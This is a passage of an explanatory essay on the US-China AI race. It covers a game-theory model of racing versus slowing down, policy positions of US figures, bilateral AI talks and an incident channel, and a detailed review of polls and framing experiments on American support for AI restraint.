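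China would also prefer that both countries slow down, since it expects 6 from that and 4.05 from a race. An agreement that both had to keep would therefore suit both, even though they disagree about the danger. But only China would be tempted to cheat, because it estimates that racing in secret would raise its result from 6 to 7.2, while the United States estimates that doing so would lower its own from 6 to 4.8.

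The American decision to race is also quite sensitive to the assumed numbers. If new evidence raised China's estimate from 0.1 to 0.3, going slowly together would become stable. If coming second were worth 4 instead of 2, the United States would do better by going slowly alone (2.4) than by racing (1.8). The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how bad a Chinese lead would be, which people who make the rivalry argument rarely specify.

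*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman at Oxford, strongly influenced this way of modelling AI races. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows when the teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has reason to take fewer precautions.

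### What the game leaves out

Each country in the game chooses once and can't check on the other. Real governments can take small steps and watch for a response, if they can verify it. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, so Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on tracking chips. A better training method is much harder to detect, because it may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops.

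Spying could make rivalry with China a reason to slow down. If Chinese agents can copy an American model soon after a company trains it, racing ahead also speeds up China. Spending a few months on security might protect the American lead better than spending them on the next model.

Export controls let one country slow the other without its consent, but China can get around them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. New American rules in November were aimed partly at the rented data centres. If they work, China's choice between fast and slow will matter less than it does in the game. But based on the Oxford model,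 they could make the race more dangerous if they mainly increase hostility.

Finally, neither country acts as a single decision-maker. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. Coxon said that people at Anthropic trusted nobody else to act responsibly, and that includes other American companies. A federal law could slow all of them equally without changing their order, so an American company can't cite China as its reason for not waiting for its American competitors. China is relevant only to how long all of them should wait.

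### The critics' case

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has criticised talk of an AI race for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave argued that such talk is risky even if nobody is racing. It can lead people to treat careful discussion as dispensable and foreigners as enemies. It can also start a real race, which would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and could bring governments into conflict.

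His later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), disputes the premise that China will not slow down. He argues that Americans who describe a US-China race to superintelligence have little evidence that the Chinese government is racing. Chinese policy has put far more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on building superintelligence. On this view, Washington may provoke Beijing into starting the project it fears and rule out cooperation that was still possible.

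The Manhattan Project is a well-known precedent. Many scientists joined it because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work went on and hardly anyone reconsidered it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving because of that evidence.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that things have changed since he wrote. By mid-2026 Chinese developers were reportedly pursuing self-improving AI, and Huawei's Eric Xu wanted them to speed up. China could also overtake a country that has stopped just by continuing to improve its models, even if it isn't aiming at superintelligence.

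But the same evidence counts against the premise that American restraint would change nothing. Chinese developers mostly say they are hurrying because they are behind the Americans, and their leaders see the danger as distant partly for that reason. A slower American pace might relieve some of the pressure on them, or it might equally encourage them by making it look easier to catch up. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The United States has not tried slowing down, so there is little evidence for either response.

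Halt advocates reject the premise that a Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk. They argue that a superintelligence nobody can control will kill Americans whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou, so no lead is worth having. This objection is strong for anyone who already agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, but weaker against people who worry mostly about what AI can do before superintelligence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An advantage in hacking, for example, could matter a great deal while both countries still control their systems.

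### Four American answers

American politicians and executives who take the rivalry seriously still disagree about what to do. Four positions from 2026 show the range.

| Who | Should American AI slow down? | What to do about China | Reply to the rivalry argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | No | Stay ahead, and talk about incidents | Accepts it |
| Dario Amodei | Yes, as far as the lead allows | Restrict chips, then seek agreements that can be verified | America can slow down somewhat and still lead |
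| Bernie Sanders | Yes, with a pause | Negotiate a pause on both sides | China might agree |
| Steve Bannon | Only after sanctions on chips | Cut off its supply first | America can make China slow down |

Trump's argument that a slowdown would risk America's lead over China is hard to reconcile with selling China chips that could help it catch up. Chinese buyers can get licences for Nvidia's H200 processor, and Trump lobbied to bring back Jensen Huang, one of the strongest supporters of such sales, after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but that is harder to argue now that Bessent himself says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips.

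The slowdown Amodei proposes depends on democracies having a lead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, part of which they could use to build AI more carefully. His September plan also starts with the democracies. In terms of the game, he wants to slow the laggard enough that the leader no longer has to choose between racing and losing. But nobody knows how long the buffer is. If Chinese companies are only months behind, it may be too short to allow the one or two extra years that he thinks safety research needs.

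Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, thinks the United States and China can agree. The two Chinese experts who spoke at his Capitol Hill meeting in April are an encouraging sign, but they can't commit Beijing to anything. The Chinese government has reacted badly to American companies' proposals for a pause. It might react differently to an offer from the American government that bound both sides equally, but no American president has made one.

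Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, is the most surprising of the four. He signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, so his view of the danger is close to that of the halt advocates, but he wants sanctions on chips first. Sanctions would address the worry that China might continue developing AI, and they appeal to voters who distrust both Silicon Valley and Beijing. The risk is that they would ruin the chance of a later deal, since Chinese officials already cite export controls as proof that American safety talk is insincere.

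Events in November partly tested that risk. China's Commerce Ministry said that the new chip rules violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its own pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. So Beijing didn't immediately abandon those understandings. It may only have been waiting to see how strictly Washington enforced the rules, and a complete ban on chips would hurt China much more.

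### The White House accord

Trump did accept some outside checks. On 29 September he signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

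The accord's outside auditors are a little like Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the accord has no equivalent of his limits on speed. This makes it easy to combine with the rivalry argument, because a check that never delays a model gives competitors no advantage. The two would be harder to reconcile if an auditor found a serious fault in a model just as a Chinese competitor was about to release its own, since the company would have a moral obligation to wait but a commercial reason to go ahead.

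### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have talked about AI despite their rivalry. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024, under Biden. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed it again at trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the New York discussion as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism.

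Xi's visit to Washington that week produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

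Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to run the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on when to pass a report on. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim of the Hugging Face attack had been a Chinese company, the attack would probably have met Triolo's standard but might not have met Chan's.

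Chinese commentators have raised similar questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks define what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. It also proposed rules on which incidents to report and how quickly. Its call for rules on what should happen to a side that doesn't report goes well beyond a telephone line.

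A working channel could prevent one kind of disaster that the game leaves out. If American agents got into a Chinese power grid by accident, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing otherwise. The article also quotes Chan's view that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk.

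None of this would slow anyone down. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That should reduce the risk from each racer, which is clearly good if both are racing anyway. In the game, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the value of a two-way race from 2.45 to 3.2. But going slowly together is no longer stable once p falls below 0.25, so better safety methods can make a race harder to end even as they make it less deadly.

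Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced no major breakthrough, but both sides promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, that is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other complies.

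It isn't clear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might satisfy the White House's wording, but it doesn't seem to have been the formal dialogue. Five days later, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), still carried a note that the next round was due that month. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had agreed to meet on 27 November. Neither government seems to have publicly confirmed that they met that day. The two presidents were due to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce runs out on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

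## Polls and experiments that test the effect of rivalry

An American president who wanted to slow AI development, alone or by agreement with China, would need voters to accept it. When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety and speed, most usually choose safety, even if the question mentions China. Support for restraint seems weaker when the question states that the United States could lose its lead, especially among people who voted for Trump. But few of these results come from experiments, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the mention of China.

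### Politico's poll of September 2026

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Trump dismissed the idea on the 14th, so some people answered before he did and others after. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 63% in the headlines combines all three groups, and about four in ten of those people saw only a moderate risk.

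Public First also asked respondents whether AI was already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. The table shows the answers by respondents' 2024 vote, from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
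| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 16% | 13% |

The two groups of voters were equally likely to give the most alarmed answer, and differed mainly over whether the risk was significant. They disagreed more about a pause, which Trump voters favoured by four points. That lead could easily be due to chance if Trump voters made up about 30% of the sample. The share giving no opinion was higher in the whole sample than in either group, so people who voted for neither candidate must have been much less sure.

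The reported margin of error of 2.2 points is probably too small because it doesn't account for weighting. The words "good enough" may also have increased support for the pause among people who are content with current AI and not particularly afraid of future AI.

About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

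The question about pausing or continuing didn't mention China. Public First separately asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Americans were split, according to a Politico passage quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Politico added that many people, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries.

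This is a better comparison than one between two separate polls, because the same people answered both questions at the same time. It suggests that the prospect of falling behind makes a slowdown less popular. Goddard gives no percentages, though, so it isn't clear how far the 17-point lead for a pause shrank. The wording also differs beyond the mention of other countries, since "slow down" is milder than "pause".

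### Trump voters in May

Politico's *Poll* describes an earlier survey, from May 2026, with a more explicit choice. Respondents could prioritize making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then developed it faster, or developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%.

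Only 13% of Trump voters said the government should leave AI to the market, and about three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, took the results to mean that Americans want a moderate outcome and don't want to "shut the whole thing down".

MAGA voters were also the most likely to think the administration had done enough to ensure that America leads in AI (55%, compared with 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters). Some of the support for beating China may therefore come from loyalty to a president who talks about it often.

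The May question mentioned China, but there was no majority for speed even among Trump's most committed supporters. Comparing this result with September's, when 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause and the question left China out, does not isolate the effect of mentioning China. The May question asked about regulation, which is a smaller demand than a pause, so mentioning China could have reduced support while the milder demand increased it.

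### How a framing experiment works

A *framing experiment* can separate these effects. Researchers write two versions of a question that differ only in the part they want to test, such as the words "even if China continues", and randomly assign each respondent to one of them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, age and all other traits, measured or not. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the extra words caused the difference.

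Suppose 1,000 people see each version, and support for a pause is 55% among those whose version does not mention China and 42% among those whose version does. Mentioning China then lowered support by about 13 points. With groups this size, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about four points.

A correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment. If people who distrust China are more likely to oppose a pause, their distrust might be the reason, or being Republican might explain both opinions.

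In an older survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice about AI development. Support for rapid development rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, after respondents heard about the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI. As with the Harvard audience, there was no comparison group, so some respondents may have just given the answer they thought the pollster wanted.

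### The arms-race experiment of 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ran one of the first framing experiments on AI and China in 2018 and published it the following year. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains the design. All 2,000 American respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A computer then assigned them at random to one of four groups. One group read nothing more, and the others each read a short news article:

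- The nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official.
- The arms-race article said that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

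Only the arms-race article clearly changed agreement with military investment, lowering it by 27%, according to GovAI. This is presumably a fall in the average rating rather than the share of people who changed sides. None of the articles, including the nationalist one, clearly changed support for cooperation.

Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, which is odd because both articles described the same danger. Respondents may have trusted Musk more on this subject, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted from the warning. The result could also be luck, since three articles and two statements gave six effects to test. Even if no article had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one of the six would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

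Many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between their answers on the two. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read the arms-race article, so the article may have led a few of them to see a conflict.

The experiment can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned China, because the group given no article had also read about the arms race. It does suggest that once people have a race in mind, another patriotic argument adds little. But it concerned military spending and took place years before ChatGPT, so it may be a poor guide to how voters would react to Amodei's proposal today.

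### Military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is a newer, non-experimental study that covers both sides of the rivalry. It analyses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

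Jungherr and colleagues found no clear connection between trust in China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. Under the rivalry argument, people who distrust China should be more supportive of military AI. The survey asked how far respondents trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world, which is a broader question than Pew's about who can regulate AI.

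In some countries, support for military AI varied very slightly with trust in Russia or the United States. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive. In the United States and Britain, people who trusted the United States more were more supportive. In Italy, for example, three points less trust in Russia on the seven-point scale went with only about 0.15 points more support.

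Opinions about military force in general predicted support better. People who were three points more *hawkish*, meaning readier to accept the use of force and to want a strong military, were about half a point more supportive. The best predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. People who scored three points higher on that belief were 1.35 points more supportive.

Jungherr and colleagues had also expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive of it. One possible reason, similar to the rivalry argument, is that people who think AI is dangerously powerful don't want their own country to be without it. The study can't confirm this, because everyone answered the same questions at one time. People who tend to choose high numbers on every scale could produce the same pattern.

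The lack of a link between trust in China and support for military AI is similarly uncertain. If almost all Americans distrust China, too few trust it for a useful comparison. The study still gives reason to doubt that hostility to China explains much of the public's support for military AI. Differences between countries were also small, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in support. The rest was among people in the same country.

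### Preferences for regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used random assignment in a study that included China and two European countries. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, at least 2,000 in each. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred. A computer varied three features of each proposal at random:

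- whether the aim was innovation or safety
- whether governments or technology companies were in charge
- whether the rules were national or international

This design, called a *conjoint experiment*, varies the features independently so that researchers can work out how much each one affects the choice. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its aim was safety (roughly 56% against 44%). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much, with small preferences for government and for international rules.

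Respondents in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules to national ones. In the two rival countries, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think this difference reflects the two countries' strong position in AI, as similar studies of trade and the environment have found. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it because the proposals didn't mention a rival.

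However, pooled across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or at work. If rivalry simply made people want to act alone, we would expect support for common rules to be weakest for warfare.

Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety over innovation. The preference was weaker in China and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072; the usual threshold is 0.05). If Chinese people had no preference, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that they also lean towards safety.

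Lundgren and Tallberg also measured *internationalism*, defined as support for collaboration on global problems even when it reduces national sovereignty. More internationalist people had a stronger preference for international rules, whereas left-right political position made no difference to the choice of design. The finding about internationalism is a correlation, since researchers can't assign people to be internationalists. It suggests that an American leader who wanted support for an agreement with China might have to persuade people that giving up some freedom of action is worthwhile, as well as warn them about AI.

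### Slowing down alone, together or under inspection

Unilateral restraint differs from restraint that China has agreed to and inspectors can verify. Existing polls cover both, but usually with different questions and different respondents.

The strongest result on support for restraint by the United States alone comes from the polling company Change Research. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules in April 2026, even if that might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the two-country game, the case for racing depended heavily on how bad it would be to come second. Most of these voters evidently didn't think it bad enough to give up stricter rules. But in a March 2025 survey by the same company, majorities wanted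 to keep America's lead and to slow China's development of AI.

Voters were almost evenly split in a May 2026 Fox News poll: 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49% preferred it to act independently. Voters aged 65 and over favoured coordination by nine points, while those under 30 were evenly divided. The 49% did not necessarily want faster AI development, since acting independently could mean strict American rules or hardly any.

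A spring 2025 RAND survey of 2,000 adults is more encouraging for international bodies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports whom respondents would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the named options, multinational partnerships and government-business partnerships were the most popular, even though most respondents were worried about a Chinese lead.

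People who worried more about China were somewhat more likely to choose the American government or private companies. Each extra point of worry on a 0-to-10 scale was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the government rather than "none of the above", but had no significant association with choosing a multinational partnership. So worry about China seems to increase some people's confidence in American institutions without turning them against international ones. But respondents weren't told whether China would belong to the partnership, and many may have imagined a group of allies.

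The best evidence on an enforced agreement comes from a poll about weapons. Researchers at CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. One opposing argument was that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. After considering the arguments, 74% favoured the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Overall support had been 81% in 2024.

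That is more than the 51% who supported coordinating regulation, and the agency may be part of the reason. Only 4% of Americans told America's New Majority Project that they greatly trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI, and inspection makes that trust less necessary. Support may also be higher because killer robots are an unusually unpopular use of AI and because the Maryland respondents had time to consider both sides.

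A single experiment could test whether inspection affects support for a pause. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a pause with no mention of China, a pause by the United States alone, a pause that both countries promise, or one that inspectors verify. They would need nearly 1,600 people for each version, or about 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two versions. Running the same experiment in China would show whether people there also care more about what the rival does than about the pause itself.

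### How to get either majority

Asking Americans how important it is to win the AI race can make them appear to support it. In the spring 2025 survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead at least that high. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) interpreted this as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a competition the country must win. But the same respondents preferred to have partnerships run the most capable systems.

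The result also depends on the cutoff the pollster uses. In June 2026, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. That is far below RAND's 72% but close to the roughly 45% of RAND's respondents who gave a 9 or a 10, so public opinion could easily have been the same in both surveys.

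A pollster could get a majority for restraint by not mentioning China. Time reported in 2024 that 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, in polling by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Gallup found that 80% would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% would put speed first, though that option involved giving up some data security, which has little appeal even to people who aren't worried about AI. In March 2025, 62% of voters wanted strict rules even if these slowed innovation, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*.

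The table arranges the forced choices by what the question said about the cost of restraint.

| Source | Stated cost of restraint | For restraint | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, by 2024 | None | 82% | 8% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | None, but the alternative offers large benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | None, but the alternative is to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
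| Gallup | AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Politico, May 2026, MAGA voters only | China develops faster | 42% | 42% |

The Fox News question mentioned China and 80% still chose caution, so mentioning China is evidently not enough to produce a majority for speed. But that question didn't state that a careful country would fall behind, so people could choose caution and assume that America would keep its lead. The Politico question in May ruled out that assumption. However, the even split is for MAGA voters alone, and Swartz's result shows that the wider electorate can still favour strict rules when a question states the same drawback.

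Questions about losing the lead also assume that people think America has one. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of Americans believe that China is ahead in developing AI, 12% believe that the United States is, and another third aren't sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may see less to lose by slowing down, or may feel that the country has to hurry. Asking people only about keeping the lead can't distinguish these reactions.

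Several sponsors have an interest in the results. America's New Majority Project advised readers that the threat of Chinese leadership can "soften support for restrictions", which suggests it was partly testing a campaign message. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the United States to win the technological competition with China, and low public confidence helps its case for more investment. In its survey with Gallup, only 15% were confident that America would have the most advanced AI in a decade (Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025)).

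Groups that want restrictions commission polls too. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members could lose work to AI, paid for the survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Its finding is easier to believe because AP-NORC, which has no such stake, also found that Americans rate human control of AI well above competing with China.
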